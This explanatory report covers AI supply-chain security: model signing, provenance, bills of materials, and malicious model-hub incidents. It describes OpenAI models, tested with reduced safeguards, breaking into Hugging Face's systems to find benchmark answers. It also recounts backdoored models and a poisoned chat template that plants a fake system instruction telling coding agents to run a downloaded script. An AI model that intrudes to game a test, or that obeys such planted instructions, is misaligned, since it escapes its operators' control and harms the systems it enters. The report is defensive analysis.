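# Security of AI Supply Chains: Model Signing, Provenance, Verifiable Pipelines and Bills of Materials

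## What is an AI supply chain, and what do its security practices check?

An AI supply chain is the set of models, datasets, software and services from which an organisation assembles an AI system, together with the people who supply them. Most organisations adapt a large model that someone else trained and run it on software that other people wrote. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) measured the software part of this chain in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*. They chose 48 open-source projects that together fill every role in a typical system, from collecting data to answering users, and traced their dependencies, the other packages each project needs to work. This led them to 11,508 packages and roughly 392 million lines of code. Packages that an operator never chose contributed nearly four lines of code for every line in the 48 projects themselves.

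Models and datasets add to that count. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025) lists them, along with specialised development platforms, as components that ordinary software supply chains lack. An artefact is any file that somebody produces, passes on or runs in building an AI system, such as weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), a dataset, a package or configuration settings. Open-source developers had to deal with strangers' files long before AI developers did, and AI developers have begun to adopt their tools, chiefly signatures, provenance records and bills of materials. How much risk these tools remove depends on what each one checks, as the example of a single ordinary system shows.

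### One system, from download to service

Suppose an insurance company wants an assistant that answers customers' questions about their policies. Its engineer goes to Hugging Face, the largest model hub, a site for downloading models and datasets. Stalnaker, Wintersgill and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Learning Model and Dataset Documentation*, extracted 760,460 models and 175,000 datasets from it. The engineer picks an open-weight model, one whose developer lets anyone download the weights. She downloads a folder containing several large files of weights, a small configuration file that describes the model's structure, a tokenizer file that turns text into the numbers the model works on, and sometimes code for loading the model.

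She then fine-tunes the model, training it further on a smaller set of examples so that it specialises. The company buys these examples, a few thousand customer questions with good answers, from a data vendor. Fine-tuning produces either a complete new set of weights or an adapter, a small file of adjustments that works properly only with the exact base model it was trained on. Next she quantises the result, storing the weights at lower precision so that the model runs on smaller machines. Finally she serves it with open-source packages, such as the inference engine vLLM, inside a container image (a bundle of system libraries and other software that another supplier maintains).

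| Stage | Artefacts | Who could alter them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Download | Weights, tokenizer, configuration, loading code | The model's developer; whoever controls the uploading account; hub staff, or an intruder at the hub |
| Fine-tuning | Purchased dataset, training script, new weights or adapter | The data vendor, its annotators and its own sources; company staff; the cloud provider that runs the machines |
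| Conversion | Quantised weights | Maintainers of the conversion tool; a stranger, if the company downloads a ready-made quantised copy instead |
| Serving | Inference engine, its dependencies, container image, deployment settings | Maintainers of each package; anyone who steals a maintainer's credentials; the package registry; the build service that turns source code into packages |

The stages are less orderly in practice than in the table. Stalnaker and colleagues point out that machine-learning supply chains branch and loop, because one model's output can become another model's training data. If another model produced the vendor's "good answers", that model and its own datasets and suppliers also belong to the insurer's chain. Model names can also be misleading. A quantised copy has different bytes from the original and can give measurably different results, yet Cesarano and Monperrus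 observe that people often still call it by the original's name.

### Four questions about the same files

The engineer's simplest check is whether she has the same bytes that the developer released. She uses a hash, a short value that a program computes from a file and that changes if any byte of the file changes. The developer publishes a hash for each weights file, and she compares it with the hash of her own copy. A match shows that her copy is the one the developer released only if the published hash came from the developer. An intruder who has taken over the developer's account on the hub can replace both the file and its hash, and the hashes will still match.

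So she also needs a signature, which shows who vouches for the hash. Traditionally, the developer signs the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An intruder who can edit the hub page but does not have the private key cannot sign a substitute file as the developer. Sigstore, a public signing service, replaces the long-lived key with a short-lived identity, and OpenSSF Model Signing covers all the files of a model with a single signature. She still has to know whose signature to expect, because if she downloads a stranger's copy of the model, the stranger's signature on it will also be valid.

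Neither check shows how the file was made. Provenance records who made an artefact, from what inputs and by what process. For software, it is usually an attestation, a signed statement about an artefact, that a build service signs. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an open specification that grades how trustworthy a build and its provenance are. Its *Threats & mitigations* goes through the possible attacks one by one, and several apply to the insurer's inference engine. An attacker could copy the engine's source code into his own repository, add malicious code, and have the usual build service build it. The service would sign accurate provenance naming the attacker's repository, and the insurer's verification tool would reject the package because the provenance doesn't name the official one. If he changed the provenance to name the official repository, its signature would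 no longer verify. If he modified a genuine package after the build, its hash would no longer match the one in the provenance.

All three rejections require the insurer to have recorded which repository and build service to expect, and to have configured the tool to refuse packages without provenance. The same document describes attacks that SLSA cannot prevent. A producer who deliberately ships harmful code will have valid provenance for it, and the only remedy SLSA offers is to choose producers carefully. The specification also does not address typosquatting, in which an attacker registers a name similar to that of a popular package and waits for someone to request it by mistake.

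The last question is what the system contains. A software bill of materials, or SBOM, is a machine-readable list of a piece of software's components, often compared to the ingredients list on a food packet. An AI bill of materials, or AIBOM, adds models, datasets and other AI components. The AIBOM for the insurer's assistant would list the base model, the purchased dataset and every package, with versions and hashes. *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026), a policy memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, proposes that the list also separate a model's supplier, from whom the company obtained it, from its origin, the organisation that trained it. The two differ when the engineer has downloaded a copy that a third party uploaded. A bill of materials becomes useful when someone reports a flaw in a component and the company needs to know whether it uses that component.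 It does not show that the components are safe, since a complete and accurate list can include a poisoned dataset.

A file can pass one check and fail another. The insurer's base model may match its published hash and carry the developer's valid signature while nobody outside the developer knows what data went into it. The package registry may hold flawless provenance for an engine with a serious bug. Much existing code makes none of these checks. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, published in October 2026, examined how open-source projects pull in models with known vulnerabilities. It repeatedly found correct, conventional-looking code that loads a model without checking its identity or integrity at that point, a habit it calls "provenance-blind integration".

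### Why software security came to these tools

Two episodes did most to push these practices into public policy, and they exposed different weaknesses.

SolarWinds sells network-management software named Orion. Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service began breaking into the company's networks in September 2019, according to *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response (infographic)* (2021) by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency. The intruders did a trial run with harmless test code, then from February 2020 inserted hidden code into a file that later went out in Orion's regular updates. Nearly 18,000 customers received a compromised update, and the intruders spied on a much smaller number of valuable targets, including federal agencies. The security firm FireEye discovered the operation after detecting an intrusion into its own systems. Atlantic Council's *Broken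 Trust Report Summary* (2021) dates the first public disclosure to December 2020.

The Orion attack unsettled security engineers because the tampering took place inside the vendor's own development infrastructure, so the malicious component reached customers through the normal release process. BTW Media's *SolarWinds Orion and the Build System Compromise* stresses that the component was digitally signed. A customer who checked the update's hash and signature would have found nothing wrong. Provenance moves the check from the finished file to the build. It would have helped with Orion only if the intruders, who were already inside the build, had been unable to write the provenance too. For this reason, SLSA's higher levels require provenance signing to be out of the build's reach.

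President Biden responded within months, signing *Executive Order 14028* on 12 May 2021. The order required the National Institute of Standards and Technology to issue guidance on securing the software supply chain. The guidance had to cover giving purchasers an SBOM for each product, keeping accurate data on the provenance of code, and attesting, "to the extent practicable", to the integrity and provenance of open-source components. *President Biden Issues Executive Order to Overhaul Software Supply Chain*, by the law firm Akin Gump, cites the administration's fact sheet for the link to SolarWinds, but also describes the order as the product of years of growing concern.

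Log4Shell, a vulnerability in Log4j, came seven months after the order and involved no tampering with the supply chain. Log4j is a free Java library that records what a program is doing, and developers have embedded it in thousands of other packages. In 2013 its volunteer maintainers accepted a feature that let an attacker take a high degree of control over a machine, which an engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported in November 2021. Every copy of Log4j was genuine, but the copies were hard to find. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), the official US inquiry, found that there was no list of the products that included Log4j, and one federal department reported spending 33,000 hours on its response.

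This is the textbook argument for bills of materials, and it is a good one. But when the Cyber Safety Review Board spoke to groups representing organisations that already used SBOMs, none reported having used them to locate vulnerable copies of Log4j. The Board blamed inconsistent field descriptions, missing version numbers and a lack of automation among recipients, and it recommended better tooling. As of 2022, then, the case for SBOMs rested on their expected benefits.

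### What changes when the artefact is a trained model

Cesarano and Monperrus divide artefacts into symbolic and trained ones. Symbolic artefacts include training scripts, container images and serving configurations. People wrote their logic explicitly, so a reviewer can read them or regenerate them from source and work out what they will do. Weights are trained artefacts that encode behaviour in learned numbers, and inspection alone does not reveal that behaviour. A reviewer can find an added line by comparing two versions of a script, but comparing two versions of a weights file shows many small numerical changes, which honest fine-tuning also produces.

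A security team's tools look for dangerous code, but a dataset such as the insurer's file of questions and answers is never run as code. Yet anyone who edits that file can change what the assistant tells customers. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) notes that a poisoned or unrepresentative dataset can introduce weaknesses that an analysis of software dependencies will not detect. It also observes that in many regulated settings the raw data cannot or should not go into the bill of materials, so the bill has to identify the data by reference and by hash.

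The third difference undermines software's strongest check, the reproducible build. Building the same source code in the same environment gives exactly the same output, so an independent party can rebuild a package and compare hashes, and a mismatch reveals tampering. Training is not reproducible in this way, because the order in which graphics processors finish their work varies from run to run, and the order in which a computer adds decimal fractions slightly changes the sum. These differences compound over millions of training steps, so a mismatch is not evidence of tampering, since two honest runs of the same procedure on the same machines end with different weights and therefore different hashes.

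Cesarano and Monperrus conclude that an attacker who takes over a legitimate training cluster can produce a model with planted behaviour and a valid chain of attestations, and that no outsider can expose it by repeating the run. With signed provenance for training, users trust whoever signed the statement rather than the file itself. Cesarano and Monperrus think the problem can be reduced, because other steps in the chain are usually repeatable. Ordinary hash checks can cover preparing the data, converting the file format and quantising the weights, so the insurer could quantise its model on two separate machines and compare the results. Only the training step would then rest on trust in a signed account.

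### Three harms

Attacks on this chain do three sorts of damage, and the tools are of very unequal use against them.

Malicious code that runs when a file is loaded is the threat most familiar to a security team. Some file formats for model weights can also hold instructions, which run when a program opens the file. Cesarano and Monperrus recount that in February 2024 researchers disclosed about one hundred models on Hugging Face that would run an attacker's code on any machine that loaded them. Packages can carry such code too. Early in 2026 attackers published a backdoored release of LiteLLM, a widely used package for connecting applications to language models, and it stole cloud credentials and access keys. For the insurer, an infected model or package would mean an intruder on its servers, regardless of what the assistant told customers.

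In substitution or impersonation, the engineer gets a different artefact from the one she intended. Somebody swaps the file behind a name she trusts, or lures her to a similar name. Hashes and signatures work best against this, provided she starts from the right name and the right signer. An impostor file usually carries one of the other harms too, but substitution is worth treating separately because a defender can stop it without understanding the file's contents.

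Altered model behaviour is the harm that most distinguishes AI from other software. A model can load cleanly, run no foreign code and pass its tests even though someone has changed what it does. The clearest example is a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. The insurer's assistant, for instance, might answer normally until a message contains a certain phrase, and then reveal what it should withhold. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg demonstrated in 2017 that a maliciously trained model can pass standard validation while the attacker controls it through chosen inputs. An attacker can also plant a backdoor through the training data, without touching the weights. Carlini and Terzis did this to one type of image model by contaminating 0.01 per cent of its training data, and a dishonest annotator at the insurer's data vendor could alter a far larger share. Even then,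 every hash could match, every signature could verify and the bill of materials could list the dataset correctly. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026), which proposes a system for enforcing signed claims about how developers train and release models, acknowledges that subtle backdoors may need validation designed for the particular task.

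## How have attackers used model repositories?

Attackers have mostly used model repositories to get their own code onto other people's machines. None of the cases below relied on a backdoor in the weights, perhaps because attackers find stolen passwords more profitable. But security firms can recognise password stealers and have no comparable way to recognise backdoors, so published cases probably understate how often people tamper with models.

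### Files that run code when a program opens them

For years, most researchers saved trained models with pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, which Python carries out in order as it opens the file. One type of instruction calls a function, and the file supplies both the function's name and its inputs. Normal model files use this instruction to rebuild arrays of numbers, but an attacker can use it to run system commands when an engineer loads the file. Python's developers can't remove this ability without breaking the format, because pickle has to call functions to rebuild most kinds of object.

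Hugging Face checks uploaded pickles with Picklescan, which looks for functions on a list of dangerous ones. Researchers at the security firm ReversingLabs found malicious models on the hub that Picklescan had not flagged. They also criticised the list itself, since an attacker needs only one unlisted function that can run commands, and researchers at another firm, Checkmarx, had already found such functions. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* describes a more thorough scanner, Guardian, which traces what the code in a file would do and unpacks nested archives to look for hidden payloads. This description comes from Guardian's vendor, and even a good scanner can only guess whether a file is malicious, because the file can run almost any code.

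Restricting what a file can do is a stronger defence. Since version 2.6, PyTorch, the most widely used library for training models, has by default blocked pickles that do more than rebuild weights. Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face developed to replace pickle, is more restrictive. A safetensors file contains only blocks of numbers and a header listing each block's name, shape and position. The loader copies the numbers into memory and never calls a function named in the file, so the format "cannot execute code by design", according to Hive Security.

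Safetensors therefore solves the problem for the weights file, but the other files in the downloaded folder can still be harmful.

### Code that the user has to approve

Some models have a structure that Hugging Face's standard libraries do not support, so their developers put Python code for loading them in the repository. The libraries run this code only if the user switches on a setting named `trust_remote_code`. Users are supposed to read the code first, but many presumably don't.

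In a case from 24 November 2026, an attacker exploited the setting with a model that posed as a version of Meta's Llama. The security company JFrog found the model on the hub, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). Its configuration file pointed the loading library to the attacker's Python code, so loading the model with the setting on ran a program that collected passwords and access keys from the machine. The attacker had also put the program in two pickle files, which recent versions of PyTorch would have refused to load.

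Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the machine that had produced it and posted that machine's secrets to the hub. The secrets showed that an AI agent had built and tested the model, and included the agent's API key and database password. JFrog has not identified the person directing the agent. Five hours later, the same account published a second malicious model, this one without weights. Hugging Face's scanners gave no warning because there was no pickle to scan. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a victim.

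The agent sent its stolen data to a repository on Hugging Face itself. *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* (Satou, 2026) describes an attacker who did much the same in April with a malicious JavaScript package, keeping the malware on the hub and the stolen data in private datasets. Victims of that campaign did not have to download a model. A company whose servers fetch models from Hugging Face has usually set its firewall to trust the site, so traffic carrying stolen data there will look ordinary unless the company separately blocks uploads.

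### How the check on remote code failed

The setting protects users only if the library applies it to all the code it loads. Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio, has about seven million downloads a month, and it did not apply the setting to all the code it loaded. Zaban and Shani (2026), researchers at the security company Zafran, published the details in *FaceHugger* on 27 July 2026.

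Before the fix, diffusers loaded a model in two phases. It first fetched the repository's configuration file, checked whether the repository contained custom code, and stopped if it did and the user had not allowed it. Otherwise, it fetched the remaining files in a separate request. In the second phase, it read the configuration again from the downloaded copy, determined again which code file to use, and ran that file without repeating the check. An attacker who could make the second phase find code that the first had missed could run arbitrary code, even if the user had not allowed custom code.

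Zaban and Shani found two ways to do this. The phases used slightly different rules for recognising a code file, so a file with a particular name got past the check and then ran. The attacker's code could also hand back a working model, which meant the user would notice nothing. This flaw, CVE-2026-44827, scored 8.8 out of 10 for severity. (A CVE number identifies a publicly recorded vulnerability.)

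The other, CVE-2026-45804, scored 7.5 and depended on timing. If the repository's owner changed the configuration between the first and second requests, diffusers would check the harmless version and run the harmful one. In the researchers' tests, the gap lasted about 0.3 seconds. That is far too short to target a chosen victim, but the owner of a popular repository could repeatedly swap harmful code in and out and catch some of the people downloading from it.

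A third record, CVE-2026-44513, covers three variants reported by the GitHub user Vancir. Two of them involve models loaded from a local folder. According to the advisory in OSV's *CVE-2026-44513*, the check was part of the download step, which the library skipped when there was nothing to download. Security teams often tell engineers to keep a vetted copy of a model in the company's own storage, but older versions of diffusers checked local copies less than fresh downloads.

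Zaban and Shani reported their two flaws on 19 March 2026, and Hugging Face fixed them on 30 April in version 0.38.0, which moved the check to the point where the library loads the code. For users who cannot update, the maintainers suggest loading models only from audited sources and searching local copies for unexpected Python files (The Hacker News, 2026). Zaban and Shani do not describe any attack that used the flaws. They also reported a related problem in transformers, Hugging Face's library for text models. In this case the user has switched the setting on, but some loading routes fetch the code in a later request, so it may differ from the code the user read. The library prints a warning but still runs the new code. Hugging Face's security team has acknowledged the flaw.

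Engineers can protect against such changes by pinning, which means requesting one exact version of a repository by its identifier. Every request then returns the same files, whatever the owner does later. Pinning does not help if the pinned version was already malicious.

### Borrowed names

On 7 May 2026 the top trending repository on Hugging Face, `Open-OSS/privacy-filter`, was a fake. It imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter (`openai/privacy-filter`), a model released in April to find and remove personal details in text (The Hacker News, 2026). HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reconstructs what happened to people who fell for it.

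The attacker had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word but changed the instructions to tell users to download the repository and run a script. The script first appeared to load a model. It then called a function that was named like an integrity check but fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it without showing it to the user. Because the command was stored on another site, the attacker could change it without editing the repository. On Windows, the final stage was a program that collected saved passwords, browser cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and screenshots. On Mac and Linux, the script failed silently.

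The repository showed about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes after less than 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers both numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". It has good evidence for the likes, since 657 of the 667 accounts had names that followed one of two automatic patterns, such as a first name, a surname and three digits. The evidence for the downloads is more circumstantial, and nobody has published a number of infected machines. So the download count is better read as an indication of how easily an attacker can fake popularity, which many users treat as a sign of safety. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it. HiddenLayer also found six repositories under another account, all from 24 April, with a nearly identical script and names that imitated models such as DeepSeek and Qwen.

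Safetensors would have made no difference here, since the victims ran the script themselves. They needed to notice that the account name was wrong.

A familiar account name may now belong to someone else. Hugging Face identifies a model by its owner's name and the model's name, and when an owner deletes an account, anyone can register that owner's name. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, showed in *Model Namespace Reuse* that an attacker can register an abandoned name, upload a model under the old model's name and wait for other people's software to request it.

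The takeover of an abandoned account name is harder to notice if the owner transferred its models than if it deleted them. If an organisation deletes its account along with its models, software that requests them gets an error, and an engineer will probably investigate. If it first transfers the models to a new account, perhaps after a merger, Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one. Once the organisation deletes the old account, an attacker can claim its name and upload a model under the same name as the original. That model takes precedence over the redirect, so users see no interruption.

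Saraf and Balassiano tried this on two cloud services that offer Hugging Face models, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. On each, they found models in the catalogue whose owners' accounts no longer existed, registered one of the account names and uploaded a model with a hidden program that opened a connection back to their computers. When they deployed the model through the cloud service, they gained access to the environment that ran it. On Vertex AI, this was an isolated container with limited reach. On Azure, they obtained the permissions of the customer's endpoint, which gave them initial access to that customer's account. They then removed the hidden programs.

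These were demonstrations, and the two researchers report no criminal use of the technique, but they found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models by names anyone could claim, some of them only in default settings or example notebooks. Google has scanned its catalogue daily for orphaned models since the researchers reported the problem in February 2025, but as of that September they considered the general risk unsolved. Their main advice is to pin versions. A version identifier depends on the contents of the repository, so if an impostor has taken over the name, a request for the old version fails instead of loading the impostor's model.

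### Content hidden inside model files

People who run models on their own computers usually download quantised copies in the GGUF format, which packs the weights, settings and a chat template into one file. The chat template is a short program that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads, and it runs before every reply. The software that runs these models, such as llama.cpp, limits what the template can do, so it can't easily attack the machine directly, but it can add text the user never sees to the conversation.

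*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports on a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, run for the security site Malspark on 26 November 2026. The scan found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts. By the following day, the models had 2,428 downloads in total.

Repositories from the account Mir2k received 1,946 of those downloads. The account created 14 repositories on 22 November. Twelve were empty and named after models that people expected soon. The other two held working "uncensored" models, with a Windows program added after the end of the weights. Programs that load GGUF files read only the parts listed in the file's header, so they ignore anything extra, whereas the safetensors loader rejects a file with leftover bytes. For four days the models did nothing unusual. On 26 November the attacker rewrote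 their chat templates so that each reply began with a command for the user to run. Pasting it into the Windows command line extracted and started the hidden program, which gave the attacker remote control of the machine.

The second account, timdedid, targeted AI coding agents, which can run commands on a computer by themselves. When a user's message contained a common phrase, the template inserted a fake system instruction to download and run a script. Both campaigns worked entirely outside the model's weights, but the second did not depend on human carelessness, because an agent with permission to run commands could run the script itself.

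The word "victims" in Düzgün's title is too strong. He notes that Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people. Mir2k's earliest downloaders had the hidden program but not the template that would have prompted them to start it. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) adds that loading the files alone does no harm. Some people may well have run the command, but a download count can't show how many.

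The scan examined 572,184 chat templates as text, without running them, and Malspark's tool also checks GGUF files for bytes beyond the end of the weights. These methods can catch a suspicious instruction in a template or a program appended to a file, but not a backdoor in the weights. A day earlier, Mir2k's templates were still clean, and only the extra bytes would have exposed its models. Antivirus software and pickle scanners raised no alert on any of the live files. All five models were still online on 27 November, and ThreatRoundup's account of 2 December repeats that date and includes no news of their removal.

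Five in 3.27 million is about one repository in 650,000, but this is a minimum for two techniques on one day. The five don't include the 13 repositories in the JFrog case from the same week, which were gone two days before Malspark's scan. Of those 13, two posed as models, nine were malformed files for testing how a loader behaved, and two were for storing stolen data. The hundred or so models that researchers disclosed in February 2024 were different again, since loading one was enough to trigger the attack. These counts can't be added together or used to show a trend. They also come from security vendors, which choose what to look for and have products or reputations to promote. That is a reason not to treat any of the counts as an estimate of how common malicious models are, but it doesn't make the individual findings doubtful, since Malspark and JFrog both published detection rules that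 others can test.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, an intruder broke into Hugging Face itself through a malicious dataset, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July. Hugging Face's servers process datasets that users upload, and datasets, like models, can include loading code and configuration files. The malicious dataset exploited weaknesses in the handling of loading code and of a configuration template to run code on a processing machine, rather than to poison a model's training. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told SC Media that data-processing pipelines get "almost none" of the security attention that applications do.

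The intruder collected credentials from that machine and moved into several internal clusters. It was an AI system acting on its own. OpenAI later said the system consisted of OpenAI models that it was testing with reduced safeguards. The models were looking for the answers to the hacking benchmark ExploitGym, according to Fortune (2026). SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* warns that OpenAI's account is preliminary and self-reported. The motive matters to users of the hub because an intruder looking for test answers has little reason to tamper with models. Hugging Face's own logs support that reading. The company later found that the only customer content the intruder accessed was benchmark solutions in five datasets, according to Elastic.

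Hugging Face's first disclosure described the company's software packages and container images as "verified clean", but said only that it had "found no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets and Spaces (small applications that users host on the site). The second claim is weaker, and the disclosure doesn't explain how the company had checked either claim. The company was then still working out whether customer data had been affected, and it advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution.

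Hugging Face published a fuller timeline on 27 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) counts about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July and places the intruder in the internal network and the source control system on 12 July. Source control holds the code that a company builds and ships, so it matters what the intruder could have changed there. Hugging Face found no unauthorised change to its code, build workflows, images or packages. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* describes such results as "bounded findings", because the absence of an unauthorised package does not show that the intruder lacked the access to publish one, and a log search covers only what was logged.

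Hugging Face's users had to take its word that the logs were complete, that the investigators had read them correctly, and that nobody had replaced a file among millions of repositories. There is no good reason to think the company got this wrong. It called in outside forensic specialists, reported the breach to the police and published far more detail than most companies do. But to check a model independently, a user needed a hash saved before 9 July or one the developer had published elsewhere, because an intruder at the hub might also have replaced the hashes published there.

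## How does model signing work, and what does a valid signature prove?

A developer who signs a model before uploading it gives users a way to check it without relying on the hub, which would have helped Hugging Face's users after July's intrusion. OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is a specification for signing whole models from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, who helped write the specification, describe it in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*.

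### One signature for a whole folder

A model is a folder of files, which makes it more awkward to sign than a single program. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes the problems with older methods. If the developer signs each file separately, someone can combine validly signed files that don't belong together, such as the weights of one version and the configuration of another. If the developer signs one archive of all the files, changing a line of the configuration means signing and redistributing many gigabytes again.

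OMS signs a list of the files instead. The developer's software does the following:

1. It computes a hash of every file in the folder, usually with the SHA-256 algorithm. It can hash several files at once, and it can split very large files into portions and hash those.
2. It writes a manifest, which lists each file's path and hash. The manifest follows in-toto, an open format for signed statements about the steps of a software supply chain.
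3. It signs the manifest, so that one signature covers the contents of the whole folder. (The tool skips the files that the version-control system git keeps for its own use.)
4. It saves the manifest, the signature and the certificate or public key needed to check them as one separate file, which the developer publishes alongside the model.

Keeping the signature in a separate file leaves the model unchanged, so the method works for any format. In its guide *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a group of technology companies, rejects putting the signature inside the model because developers would have to adapt an ever-growing number of formats.

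To verify the model, the user gives the software the folder, the signature file and the name of the signer she expects. The software checks that the signature on the manifest is valid and belongs to that signer. It then hashes the files on her disk and compares the results with the manifest. Red Hat's engineers signed one of IBM's Granite models and verified it successfully, but verification failed after they deleted its configuration file. IBM warns its users that adding a file will also cause a failure.

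According to Sigstore's *model-signing* (2025), the documentation for the tool that implements OMS, signing works with default settings but verification has no sensible defaults. Only the user can decide whose signature to accept.

CoSAI recommends that users verify a model right after downloading it and again just before loading it, because the files may change on disk. A developer who signs the model at the end of training leaves less time for a dishonest employee to alter the weights before signing.

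### Whose key is it?

A valid signature shows that whoever held a certain private key signed the manifest. The user still has to connect that key to a person or company, and OMS allows several ways to do this.

The oldest signing method uses a pair of keys that the developer makes herself. This is simple, but she has to convince users that the public key is hers, guard the private key for years and replace both if someone steals it. Software developers have often struggled with this, as Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues (2024) found in *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*. Of the signatures published in 2023, 72.9 per cent were valid on Maven Central, the main registry for Java packages, but only 48.4 per cent were valid on PyPI, the registry for Python packages. Problems with public keys accounted for over 99 per cent of the failures on both registries. Some keys had expired,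 others had been withdrawn by their owners, and many could not be found. Some developers had kept signing with keys that had already expired.

A company can instead use a certificate, a signed statement that a key belongs to a named organisation. NVIDIA does this for the models in its NGC catalogue, and users download its certificate to check the signatures. A certificate helps identify the signer, but the company still has to protect a private key for as long as the certificate lasts. The OMS tool can use keys held in special hardware, which makes them harder to steal.

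Under NVIDIA's instructions, users download the certificate from an NGC web address, and the model and signature also come from NGC. An intruder with enough control of that service could presumably replace all three. An engineer who had saved the certificate earlier, or got it by another route, would notice the replacement.

### Signing without a lasting key

Sigstore is designed so that the developer has no lasting key to lose. She logs in with Google, GitHub or Microsoft, which issues a short-lived token proving that she did. Her software creates a new key pair in memory and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the key to her account. According to the consultancy Improving, these certificates typically last about ten minutes.

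Fulcio also enters the certificate in a public log. The software signs the manifest and then discards the private key, which it never wrote to disk or sent to Sigstore. It sends the signature and certificate to a second public log, Rekor, which records the time and returns a signed receipt.

A user can still verify the model a year later, after the certificate has expired, because Rekor's receipt shows that the developer signed during the ten minutes when the certificate was valid. The user's software checks that the certificate names the expected account and that the certificate and signature are in the logs.

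A build service can log in instead of a person, and the certificate then names the automated workflow that signed the model. A company can also run a private copy of Sigstore.

The logs also help to expose misuse. If a thief gets into the developer's account and signs something, the certificate appears in a public log under her name, and neither the thief nor Sigstore can remove it without leaving evidence. However, Sigstore's *Security model* states that Fulcio does not monitor the log for unauthorised certificates and that users must do this themselves. Sigstore provides a monitoring tool, but developers have to know about it and run it.

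Sigstore's users therefore have to trust other parties besides the signer. According to Sigstore's *Threat Model*, an attacker who controlled Fulcio could issue certificates in anybody's name and sign any software with them, and one who controlled a login provider could do the same for every account there. PyPI likens this to secure websites, where browsers trust certificate authorities to confirm who runs a site, with public logs as a safeguard. If attackers took over Fulcio, Sigstore could use master keys to withdraw trust in it. Five people at different organisations hold these keys, and three of them must agree before a new top-level key comes into use.

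### An edited chat template

Suppose the insurer's engineer downloads a model with four files: the weights, the configuration, the tokenizer and the chat template. The developer signed the folder through Sigstore with the account `models@developer.example`. An intruder at the hub then added one line to the template, instructing the assistant to give people who want to make a claim a phone number that the intruder controls.

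When the engineer runs the verification, the signature on the manifest is valid and names the right account. The hashes of the weights, configuration and tokenizer match, but the hash of the template does not, so verification fails. The software detects the change by comparing hashes, without interpreting the template, so signing works as well for templates and tokenizers as for weights.

The intruder might now try to get around the check.

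| Intruder's next move | What the software finds | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Puts the new template's hash in the manifest | The developer's signature does not fit the altered manifest | Fails |
| Signs the altered model with his own account | A valid signature from the wrong account | Fails |
| Deletes the signature file | Nothing to verify | Depends on whether the company refuses unsigned models |
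| Swaps in an older model by the same developer, with its genuine signature | Files, signature and account all match | Succeeds |

The second attempt fails only if the engineer learned the right account name from somewhere the intruder could not edit. If she copied it from the model's page on the hub, she may have copied the intruder's account name. IBM avoids this problem by publishing the account that signs its Granite models, `Granite.Preview@ibm.com`, in instructions on its own website.

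The last attempt succeeds because the verification command specifies the expected signer but not the expected model. The intruder could use this to bring back a version with a known flaw. Under OMS's design, the software can combine all the hashes into one that identifies the whole model. An engineer who had recorded that hash for the version she wanted would notice the swap.

Suppose the developer is the attacker. She adds the line about the phone number herself and signs the folder. Every hash matches, the signature is valid and the account is the right one, so verification succeeds. Anyone with a Google account could sign a poisoned model this way, and the operator of the Mir2k account could have done so for each poisoned version of its models.

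Verification would also succeed if a thief broke into the developer's account and signed the model, at least until the developer noticed the entry in the log. Sigstore's *Threat Model* acknowledges this. A valid signature guarantees that someone logged in with a certain identity at a certain time and signed the file, but not that this person was entitled to use the account or that the file is any good.

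The name on a signature can also mislead more innocently. NVIDIA's catalogue includes Meta's Llama 3.1 with a badge showing that the model is signed, but the signature is NVIDIA's. It shows that NVIDIA published these files, and users have to rely on NVIDIA to know whether the files match what Meta released.

### Does a signature only move the trust?

A sceptic could say that signing has achieved little, because engineers who used to trust a web page now have to trust a signer, who may be careless, dishonest or hacked. For example, SolarWinds customers installed a backdoor that carried a valid signature.

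CoSAI concedes that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. An engineer who runs a model has to trust its developer whether or not it is signed. Without a signature, she also has to trust the hub, its staff, and any mirror or storage service that handles the files. With one, she can stop trusting most of these, but she has to rely on Sigstore and a login provider, or on the company that holds the signing key. I think that's a good trade, because a few specialised services are easier to monitor than every place a file might pass through.

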